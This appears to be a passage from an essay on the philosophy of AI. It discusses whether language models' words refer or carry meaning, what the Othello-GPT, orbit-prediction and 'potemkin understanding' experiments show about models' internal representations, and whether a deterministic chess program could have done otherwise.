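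Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, and he hoped to use neural networks as part of the solution. But a network trained only on text still seems to have the grounding problem, because its tokens are no more connected to the river Cam than a dictionary entry is.

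In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because they exploit text by people who have already connected the words to the world. They treat a statement as a hallucination if a well-informed person could not have drawn it from reliable sources. If every reliable source gave the wrong date for one of Cambridge's bridges, a model that repeated the date would be mistaken but not hallucinating, because its output is judged against what people have written. In their scheme, only people can also learn the facts independently of text, through experience.

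### Borrowing a name from other speakers

Philosophers disagree about what connects the name "Cambridge" to the city. On a causal-historical theory, people once gave the name to a place, and later speakers inherit its reference from the people they learned it from. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Luke, who first encounters the mathematician Peano's name in a single sentence. He can then use the name to refer to Peano, though he knows almost nothing about him. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) retells the story with Lucy, whose only source wrongly credits Peano with a famous proof by Kurt Gödel. When Lucy repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, so she must be referring to him.

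This theory requires only that the speaker belong to a community in which the word has the right history. A language model trains on words that people have used with such histories, so Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that if the model is part of the community, its "Cambridge" refers to Cambridge. This doesn't directly contradict Bender and Koller, who deny that a model can *learn* how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words *have* such a relation.

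The theory requires very little for a word to refer to something. The octopus's "Cambridge" might refer to Cambridge too, even though he couldn't find the city on a map. A machine's words could therefore have meaning in this sense even if the machine lacked most of what people want from someone who understands them.

Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the theory, thought that inheriting a name requires an intention. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when they use it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be slight, perhaps no more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models can or can't have this intention.

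Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that in 2021 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed an account of reference that doesn't require the intention to refer. On this account, a system can denote whatever was the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. Shared names are a problem for this account, since Cambridge, for example, is a city in both England and Massachusetts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example is "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

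Their objection assumes that a model has only one representation for each name. That is true, at most, of the first stage of processing. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains that current models then represent a word differently depending on the words around it. "Cambridge" in a sentence about Harvard and "Cambridge" in a sentence about the Cam can therefore have different representations, and different dominant sources. The objection still applies to a sentence on its own, such as "Cambridge is lovely", where nothing in the text indicates which city is meant.

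### A word's place among other words

According to conceptual role theories, a word gets its meaning from the role its associated concept plays in a person's reasoning and action. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in 2022. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye summarise their argument, a model learns enough about how expressions relate to one another to recover some of their meaning without access to the things they stand for.

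The theory works best for logical words. Anyone who is prepared to go from "it is cold" and "it is wet" to "it is cold and wet", and back again, seems to have grasped "and", which doesn't name an object they would need to have seen. Grasping "Cambridge" requires a large set of connections, such as the inference from "she lives in Cambridge" to "she doesn't live in London". On this theory, a text-trained model has meaning to the extent that its internal states are connected in the right way. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly treats it as obvious that text is enough for structural knowledge of a language, and that acting in the world also takes motor skills.

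Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a structure can fit too many things. An electronic AND gate switches its output on only when both inputs are on. This is the same pattern as the word "and", but an electrical panel that represents nothing could have it too. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the strings on either side already mean something. Names raise the same difficulty, since "a city on a river with a famous university" describes both Cambridges.

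A longer description would separate the two cities, but more detail wouldn't answer another of their arguments, which they aim at a different opponent. They imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. So the weights alone can't determine what the words are about.

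This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that conceptual role is all there is to meaning. It is less of a problem for someone who thinks meaning also depends on causal history, because the two models got their words from different communities, so those words could refer to different things even though the models' weights are identical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different answer: text, images, sound and brain signals share a semantic structure, so statistical patterns in text can encode implicit grounding. If so, very few ways of matching words to things would fit the patterns of real English. But a good fit isn't enough for reference, just as a child's doodle could match the streets of Cambridge by coincidence without being a map of them.

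### What the speaker has in mind

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think words mean something only if whoever produces them has the right intentions. Someone who says "I'm moving to Cambridge" is talking about whichever of the two cities they meant. They apply this to all words, not only ambiguous ones, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. The speaker's intention must therefore determine which conventions apply, as when "boot" means part of a car to a British speaker and footwear to a Canadian. The intention can be implicit, as long as the speaker's thought about the city explains why they used the word.

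They then argue that language models have no such intentions. A model receives only numbered tokens, and the same kind of network can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, with nothing in the input to show which it is. Its training rewards only the prediction of tokens. When a New Yorker gives directions to a university, she works out which places the question is about, remembers the trains and chooses words to express what she remembers. They say a model does none of this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that its output is strictly meaningless, like an ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence. People can still learn from the output because they read it as if a competent speaker had written it.

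The claim about ambiguity is more convincing than the claim about models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit belief by internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having such units for Cambridge, since representing places might be a good way to predict text about them. Finding out would require looking inside the model. The ant is also a poor comparison, because a chatbot would change its directions if someone explained that they meant the Cambridge with Harvard in it, while the ant's trail would stay the same.

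Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion can't support the argument that machines are only ever tools. That argument infers that machines have no beliefs or desires from their lack of semantics, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that the output has no meaning from a lack of beliefs and intentions. A defender of the tool view who relied on them would therefore be arguing in a circle. On their theory, the octopus also differs from the language models he stands for, because he wants company and intends to pass for B, so he could presumably intend to use "Cambridge" as B did. *The Singleton Fallacy* remarks that a creature who joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication.

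Cappelen and Dever have since fully adopted the opposite position. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from observable behavior, such as a system answering a person who asks how to get to Cambridge. They argue that answering a question is evidence of knowing the answer, that knowing something involves believing it, and that acting involves intending. They refuse to start from the fact that a model "just" predicts tokens, and they set consciousness aside. Some critics object that models lack grounding or a body. Cappelen and Dever reply that models either have what is supposedly missing or don't need it.

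Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the first step of this argument, because they think a model only seems to answer. Searle would too, since the people outside his Chinese room also describe its output as answers, although the man inside doesn't understand Chinese. Cappelen and Dever defend taking such descriptions literally, and the argument depends almost entirely on that defence. Once someone grants that the system really answers questions, it is hard to deny that it knows something.

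### Taking part in a practice

Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for the meaning of words in how people use them in shared activities. Bender and Koller warn against confusing this kind of use with a word's distribution in a body of text, because people use language to convey something to one another. But philosophers who accept that meaning lies in a practice can still disagree about machines. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025), Reto Gubelmann thinks that a community's norms for using words ground the meaning of those words, without any further relation to objects. The norms leave traces in training text, and models can in principle learn them, so Gubelmann concludes that the grounding problem doesn't arise for language models.

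Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a participant in a conversation must also be able to commit to what it says. If a railway clerk says that the last train to Cambridge leaves at eleven, a traveller who misses it can demand an explanation, and the clerk may have to apologise or lose the traveller's trust. A chatbot that produces the same sentence makes no commitment. People judge whether the sentence is correct and bear responsibility for acting on it. Fenoglio therefore places meaning entirely on the human side of the conversation.

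A more capable model wouldn't change this, because for Fenoglio a place in the practice isn't a capacity that a test could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a place. Experiments can't refute his view, but for the same reason it can't be used to judge how well a machine can find its way to Cambridge.

### Pictures, tools and feedback

The octopus had only text, but by 2026, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, people also used the term "language model" for systems that process images, computer code and commands to tools. A model trained on captioned photographs can learn which buildings go with the name "Cambridge". An agent can look the city up on a map and try to book a train. If the booking fails because the station doesn't exist, the error message can change what the agent does next.

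Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover such systems. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they accept that a learner with photographs or records of interaction could conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what people are trying to communicate. But the pictures have to connect with the words. They think a model trained on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of unlabelled photos would have no way to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Similarly, the octopus lives in water, but nothing in the messages shows him which word stands for it.

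Image training also supplies part of what Harnad asked for, since a network that recognises bridges has learned features that separate bridges from other things. But he wanted symbols to develop from perception, and he thought that people who proposed connecting sensors to a finished symbol system badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that symbols refer to. A model that learns from pictures and captions together is therefore closer to his proposal than a text model with a camera added afterwards.

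Human feedback is a less clear case. When people rate a chatbot's answers during its training, a rater who knows Cambridge can mark down wrong directions. Schüle thinks such training mainly controls the output and leaves a model's semantics largely unaffected, and he points to earlier GPT models that showed similar abilities without it. He notes that Mollo and Millière disagree. Ratings add information about the world that wasn't in the original text, but only what the raters know and choose to reward.

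Some philosophers think none of this solves the original problem. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes Searle's answer to the robot reply, which is that cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese". Fenoglio thinks a body wouldn't give a machine's words meaning, because only a human practice can do that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point that networks can't distinguish text from fish brains also applies to images.

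If the reply about "more Chinese" rests only on the fact that a photograph reaches the model as numbers, it would also count against human understanding, because only nerve impulses reach the brain from the eye. On a causal theory, meaning depends on where the numbers come from and what they do. A caption connects the model to Cambridge only through the person who wrote it, whereas a live camera on a robot connects it to the street in front of it. When an agent tries to book a train, the connection also runs from its words to the world. If it confuses the two Cambridges, someone may pay for a ticket to the wrong one, a practical consequence that small talk with the octopus could not have.

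## The Othello network: does a model represent what its symbols stand for?

Nobody can list everything a chatbot's training text is about, so it is hard to find out whether the chatbot has internal states that stand for things. The board game Othello makes the task easier because the whole situation at any moment is whose turn it is and whether each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its internal states for a representation of the board.

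### Learning the moves without seeing a board

Two players take turns placing discs, and Black starts. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The written record of a game doesn't include these changes. If Black opens on C5, the record contains only "C5", though the move also turns the white disc on D5 black. A reader of the record who wants to know which moves are legal thirty turns later has to work out every colour change up to that point.

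Li and colleagues trained the model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games. The moves were legal but otherwise random, so the training did not favour good moves over bad ones. The model had one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start of a game. Its weights were random at first, and nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares are neighbours.

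On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. A copy trained on a much smaller collection of championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

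### Reading the board with a probe

As the model processes a game, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. Researchers separately trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a given square was empty, black or white. Training the probe doesn't change the model.

The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% when Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves even with random weights. So training had made the board much easier to read. But these probes were non-linear, and were themselves small neural networks. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, always misclassified at least 20% of squares.

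A probe can score well even if the network doesn't use a representation of the board. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might compute the board from whatever information about the moves the network keeps. The network may also contain information about the board that it doesn't use, in which case changing that information wouldn't change the network's predictions.

### Editing the board

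Li and colleagues therefore paused the model's calculation partway through and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, such as one with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored information about the original board. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's top ten predictions and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

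The predictions now fitted the altered board almost perfectly. In this network, the state that the probe reads as a black disc on E6 is therefore a cause of the predicted moves, because changing it changes them. The probe alone couldn't establish this. Half of the 2,000 test boards were positions that no legal game can reach, so the predictions for those boards could not have been based on what usually follows such positions.

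*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had trained them to report black and white, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, so the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to as much as 99.6%, compared with about 75% for the colours. A linear probe is too simple to compute much of the board itself, so this result largely answers the worry that the probe was doing so instead of the model.

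It also made editing easier, because Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc just by adding a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine" or "yours", to the activations in each layer. The table gives the average number of wrong or missing moves per position, judged by the altered board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
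| Li and colleagues, positions that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, the model uses shortcuts as well as its representation of the board. Editing that representation still changed the model's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both together.

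Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the computer-generated games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help much and often made the results worse. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple mapping, learned without matched examples, could line up one model's representations with another's, in some cases with 99% accuracy.

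They present this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller's claim that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, but it is a weak one. Two models that have both learned from move lists may well develop the same structure, but matching them with each other doesn't connect either to anything outside the lists. The results do count against a cruder view that readers sometimes take from Bender and Koller, that a model trained on sequences can only pick up superficial patterns in them.

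### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

Someone who understands the position on a board can usually answer new questions about it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a different test on this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on only 100 labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. A model that organises what it learns around the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different routes, and should often give different labels to games that reach different positions.

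The model's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it did poorly on this test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike, about the same as a network with no Othello training. It scored 0.62 for telling different positions apart, lower than the 0.84 scored by the network without Othello training. It was especially likely to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models often recover only as much of the board as they need to predict legal moves.

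However, another of their experiments favours the view that the model had learned about the board. They trained it to answer two questions whose answers it had never needed to predict legal moves. When asked which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without the earlier Othello training. On a question about the top and bottom halves of the board, the earlier training raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.5%.

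These findings are compatible with the editing experiments. Vafa and colleagues object that when several versions of the board can be read from a network, a probe can't show which one the network uses. This is a fair objection to probes, but the editing experiments did identify a version that Othello-GPT uses to predict moves. They didn't establish that a network will use the same version when it learns something else.

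### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also explains much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

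They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which each planet's position was a pair of tokens. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (*R*² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, at most 1). They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. Even after they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

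Next they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used software to find the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the answers came instead from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

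This comparison was somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have learned the masses from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about those masses, and it still produced a wrong formula.

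The researchers tried a smaller version of the test on three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other values. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had trained on a great deal of text about physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and a person who knows Newton's law might also fail to guess that it applied.

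### A reply from the physicists' side

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues presented the positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn which places are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. Its tokens matched the true coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

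In a simpler task with waves in one dimension, they measured how this problem depends on the number of tokens, *V*, and the amount of training data, *D*. The shortfall from a perfect map was approximately

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of tokens therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Finer intervals give more precise positions, but each doubling of the number of tokens requires more than twice as much data to keep the shortfall the same.

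Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler did. They report that it developed representations of Newton's forces only when they also restricted its input to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's next position is approximately 2*r*₁ − *r*₀ + *a*(Δ*t*)², where *r*₁ is its current position, *r*₀ the previous one and *a* the acceleration that gravity causes. A network given a long record of positions can continue the ellipse, but one given only the last few needs something like *a* to predict the next position.

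The original result shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee any particular representation, but not that such networks are generally unable to represent forces. Liu and colleagues' own network, for example, could predict orbits by fitting ellipses. A network without Newton's law may still represent something about planets, just as Kepler had beliefs about them without knowing the law.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

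Othello-GPT and the orbit network were built for research, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested general-purpose language models on concepts the models could easily define. They point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus. If a model can give the right definition and still get the haikus wrong, a good exam result isn't the evidence of understanding that it would be for a person. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of that name.

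In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and when asked, it correctly said that its words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also got about 27.5% of the yes-or-no questions about recognising examples wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with a failure rate of 23%, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

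Some of the tasks were hard. For the psychological biases, the models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and expert behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with the experts about some of these posts. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but how often people fail the same tasks matters more than how strange some of the models' mistakes look.

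Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but misapplied concepts about as often as the others. In another test, a model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but later rejected that answer.

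These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they differ enough from one another that the models of late 2026 may have different failure rates. The point about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates. A definition is good evidence that a person understands because of what else is usually true of people who can give one. Whether the same things are true of a machine that can give one has to be checked separately for each kind of machine.

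### From representing to understanding

Someone who thinks Othello-GPT understands the game at least a little can point to its internal states. It has one for each square, and together they produce the right moves even on boards that legal play could never reach. This is much more than a thermostat has. If understanding means having internal states that represent a subject and guide behavior, the model has some understanding of Othello positions.

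A follower of Searle can accept all these measurements and still deny that Othello-GPT understands the game. The man in the Chinese Room could carry out the network's calculations by hand from a written list of its weights. If someone told him to add certain numbers to his working, he would hand out different symbols, but he would never learn that the symbols named squares or that there was a game. Nanda and colleagues, who already understood the game, gave one pattern of numbers the label "mine". Kim thinks the Chinese Room misdescribes modern networks, but also grants that a system can track the structure of something without grasping it.

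The researchers could not choose the labels freely, though. Li and colleagues looked for black and white with linear probes and got poor results, and the better description was one they hadn't tried. A follower of Searle can reply that this only shows that the network has a definite causal structure, which other things could share. If one reflects the Othello board across its diagonal, for example, every legal game remains legal, so nothing in the move lists determines which way round the board is. Most of the games also weren't played with discs, because a program generated them.

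This reply has less force for Othello than it would for rivers or people. Othello is an abstract game, and a position is the same whether it consists of plastic discs or marks on paper. To represent an Othello position, a network may need only to have the right structure and use it in the right way. But that makes Othello an unusually favourable case, and a network that represents a game position might still have nothing comparable for a river. Kim does cite evidence from ordinary language. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Llama 2 models, trained only on text, represented geographical coordinates and historical dates.

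Experiments like these could refute the believer's view. If editing the board had left the predicted moves unchanged, there would be little reason to say that the model used a representation of it. The orbit experiment and Vafa and colleagues' test with random labels should already persuade a believer to claim only that a network represents what its training task requires and may not be able to use that representation for much else. The potemkin results are a reason not to infer understanding from a model's correct definitions.

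These results, including the ones that look bad for the models, should not change the mind of a consistent follower of Searle. Searle's argument was about a program that answers as well as a native speaker, so it doesn't depend on machines making strange mistakes. Anyone who cites GPT-4o's failed rhymes as evidence that it understands nothing has accepted that performance is relevant, and must then count better rhymes as evidence of understanding. A follower of Searle could be persuaded by a reason to think that the right causal structure is enough for meaning, or that a machine is conscious, but probes and edits to a represented board were not designed to provide one.

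Even if Othello-GPT's states for the squares count as something like beliefs about the board, we should not credit it with much of a mind. It has nothing that resembles a wish to win, because it learned to predict moves that a program had picked at random.

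## The chess program: could a deterministic machine have done otherwise?

Othello-GPT was trained on random moves, which gave it no basis for preferring one legal move to another, but programmers write chess programs to win. A simple one lists the legal moves in a position, scores each by looking at what could follow it, and plays the move with the highest score. Suppose that in one game it scores castling at 0.3, a knight move at 0.4 and everything else lower, so it moves the knight. The program has no random element, so it will make the same move whenever it is given that position with the same settings. It compared possible actions and their consequences before it acted, which is one of the things people require of a choice, but could it have castled instead?

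The program could have castled in the sense that castling was legal, but that is a fact about the rules of chess and reveals little about the program. A faulty program that always resigned at once would still have 20 legal first moves as White. The program also could have castled in the sense that it would have done so if castling had scored 0.5. Many compatibilists favour this conditional reading of "could", which at least describes how the program works. An incompatibilist will answer that castling scored 0.3, and that nothing in the actual position could have made the program score it higher.

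### McCarthy's definition of "can"

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a definition of "can" that a program could apply to itself "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". They picture the world as a set of machines that send one another signals. Each machine's next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one machine can do, they imagine cutting its output lines and feeding in signals from outside. They say the machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on those lines would bring it about, regardless of which signals the machine will actually send.

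Their example has three machines that all start at 0. The second machine keeps a running total of the signals it receives. The first sends it a 2 and then a 1 at every later step, while the third sends it only zeros. The total goes 0, 2, 3, 4 and is never 1. The first machine can make the total 1, because a 1 on its output line at the start would do so. The third can't, because the first machine's 2 takes the total past 1 whatever the third one sends. McCarthy (2000), in *Free Will, Even for Robots*, describes the first machine's situation as "can", but "won't".

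By the same test, the chess program could have castled. If someone cuts the line from the program to the board and sends the board the command to castle, the king castles. How the program reached its decision doesn't matter, because that happens on the program's side of the cut. McCarthy and Hayes think a program that decides by reasoning should use this sense of "can" about itself. Until it has computed what it will do, it has to treat every move it could send as available, or it would have nothing to compare. It also needs this sense of "can" to learn from a defeat, by working out what would have happened if it had castled.

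What a person can do depends on where we draw the boundary between him and the rest of the world. If we draw it at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we draw it where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned to. McCarthy and Hayes also imagine an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain. If we draw the boundary there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. If we keep moving the boundary inwards, he can eventually do only what he actually does, and the word "can" becomes superfluous. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that there is no single best sense of the word.

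The answers also depend on how one divides the world into machines. A Martian might treat all the heads in a room as one machine and all the bodies as another. McCarthy and Hayes reply that very few systems can be split into parts that exchange only a few signals, and that a system with one such split is unlikely to have another. They think the usual division into separate people and things therefore has an objective advantage.

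McCarthy regards free will as a matter of degree. He ascribes none to a car, a little to a chess program because it considers alternatives, and a great deal to a person. A typical chess program scores its moves one at a time and compares only the scores. A human player compares the consequences in detail and also thinks about the set of available moves as a whole, for instance when trying to leave the opponent with few good moves. McCarthy suspects that a program would need a richer structure of choices to play as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with a millionth of the computation. He also distinguishes having choices from physical indeterminism, remarking that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices but not of whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide.

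This account explains well what a program has to assume when it deliberates, but it overstates the program's own abilities because it ignores everything that happens before the cut. If the programmer had forgotten to include castling, the program would still count as able to castle under this account.

### Castling in slightly different games

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter test in a 2002 paper. They imagined two deterministic chess programs playing each other many times, with a pseudo-random number generator to vary the games. Replaying a game with the same numbers can't show whether the losing program could have castled, because the program will do exactly what it did before. Taylor and Dennett recommend looking instead at games that differ slightly from the original. If the program castles in some of them, it could have castled in the original game.

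The program that scored castling at 0.3 and the knight move at 0.4 would probably pass this test, because moving one pawn to a different square could easily reverse the order. The program whose programmer forgot castling would fail in every position. Knowing this difference helps anyone who wants to repair the programs or bet on them, but the exact replay can't reveal it. People test human abilities in much the same way. They say a golfer who missed a short putt could have holed it if she usually holes putts like it, and they don't check by recreating the exact conditions of the miss.

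An incompatibilist can accept all this and still object that the test shows only what the program does in other games. The question was whether it could have castled in this game, with everything exactly as it was.

### List's three conditions

Christian List also wants free will to be compatible with determinism, but he thinks that conditional readings of "could have done otherwise" water it down. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions, which he considers jointly sufficient:

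1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of its actions.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting them. He adapts this method from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett sometimes defines an agent as anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by taking that stance, but List treats a successful explanation only as evidence that the system meets the conditions, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

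List argues that explaining behaviour by goals already assumes alternatives. A political scientist who explains a vote supposes that the voter had several parties to choose from, evaluated them and picked one. People who ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction usually want to know why it did that instead of stopping. Not all philosophers agree that free will requires alternatives. Dennett cited Martin Luther, who reportedly told the authorities that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, yet still seems to have acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

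Causal control requires a difference-making cause, which must pass two counterfactual tests. If a committee member's intention to vote yes makes her raise her arm, she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and she would have raised it in other similar circumstances in which she had the intention. The exact state of her neurons fails the first test. If one neuron had fired a moment later, her neurons would have been in a different state, but she would still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm. A machine has this kind of control if its actions vary more systematically with its goals and representations than with the details of its circuits.

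List assigns free will to the whole system that makes choices rather than to the computer that runs it, just as he assigns it to a person rather than to a brain. Critics of the Chinese Room argument similarly distinguished a mind that a program might produce from the man who carries out the program.

### Determined steps and an open future

The condition about alternatives seems to exclude any deterministic machine, but List argues that a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another.

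Suppose a woman in her kitchen wants a hot drink and believes that she has both tea and coffee. Many arrangements of neurons could produce this state of mind, A, but for simplicity let there be two, *a*₁ and *a*₂. By the laws of physics, *a*₁ always leads to a brain state in which she makes tea (B), and *a*₂ always leads to one in which she makes coffee (C). But A covers both *a*₁ and *a*₂, so being in A leaves both B and C possible. Her behaviour is therefore indeterministic at the level of beliefs and desires, even though her brain is deterministic at the level of neurons.

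In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List gives a larger model with six moments in time and up to three microstates for each macrostate. The detailed histories never branch, but the coarse ones do. Whether coarse histories branch depends on the system. If *a*₂ also led to tea, A would determine B. Conversely, if *a*₁ and *a*₂ could each lead at random to several brain states that all counted as making tea, the coarse description would be deterministic and the detailed one would not. So random events among the particles are neither necessary nor sufficient for openness at the level of choice.

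This is sound as mathematics. List also claims, more contentiously, that the level of beliefs and desires is the right one for judging what an agent can do. He argues that physicists accept electrons because their best theories need them, and that social scientists likewise can't explain human behaviour without treating people as agents with options. Agents and options don't appear in fundamental physics, but neither does unemployment, which people still consider real.

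### Why the chess program falls short

List denies that the simple chess program has free will, although he grants that one can describe it as choosing the best of several moves. One can describe it equally well as a system that goes from each board position to exactly one next position. That description leaves nothing out, though it mentions no goals or options. A thermostat, to which McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs, is similar because the mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler. List ascribes free will only where treating something as an agent explains its behavior clearly better.

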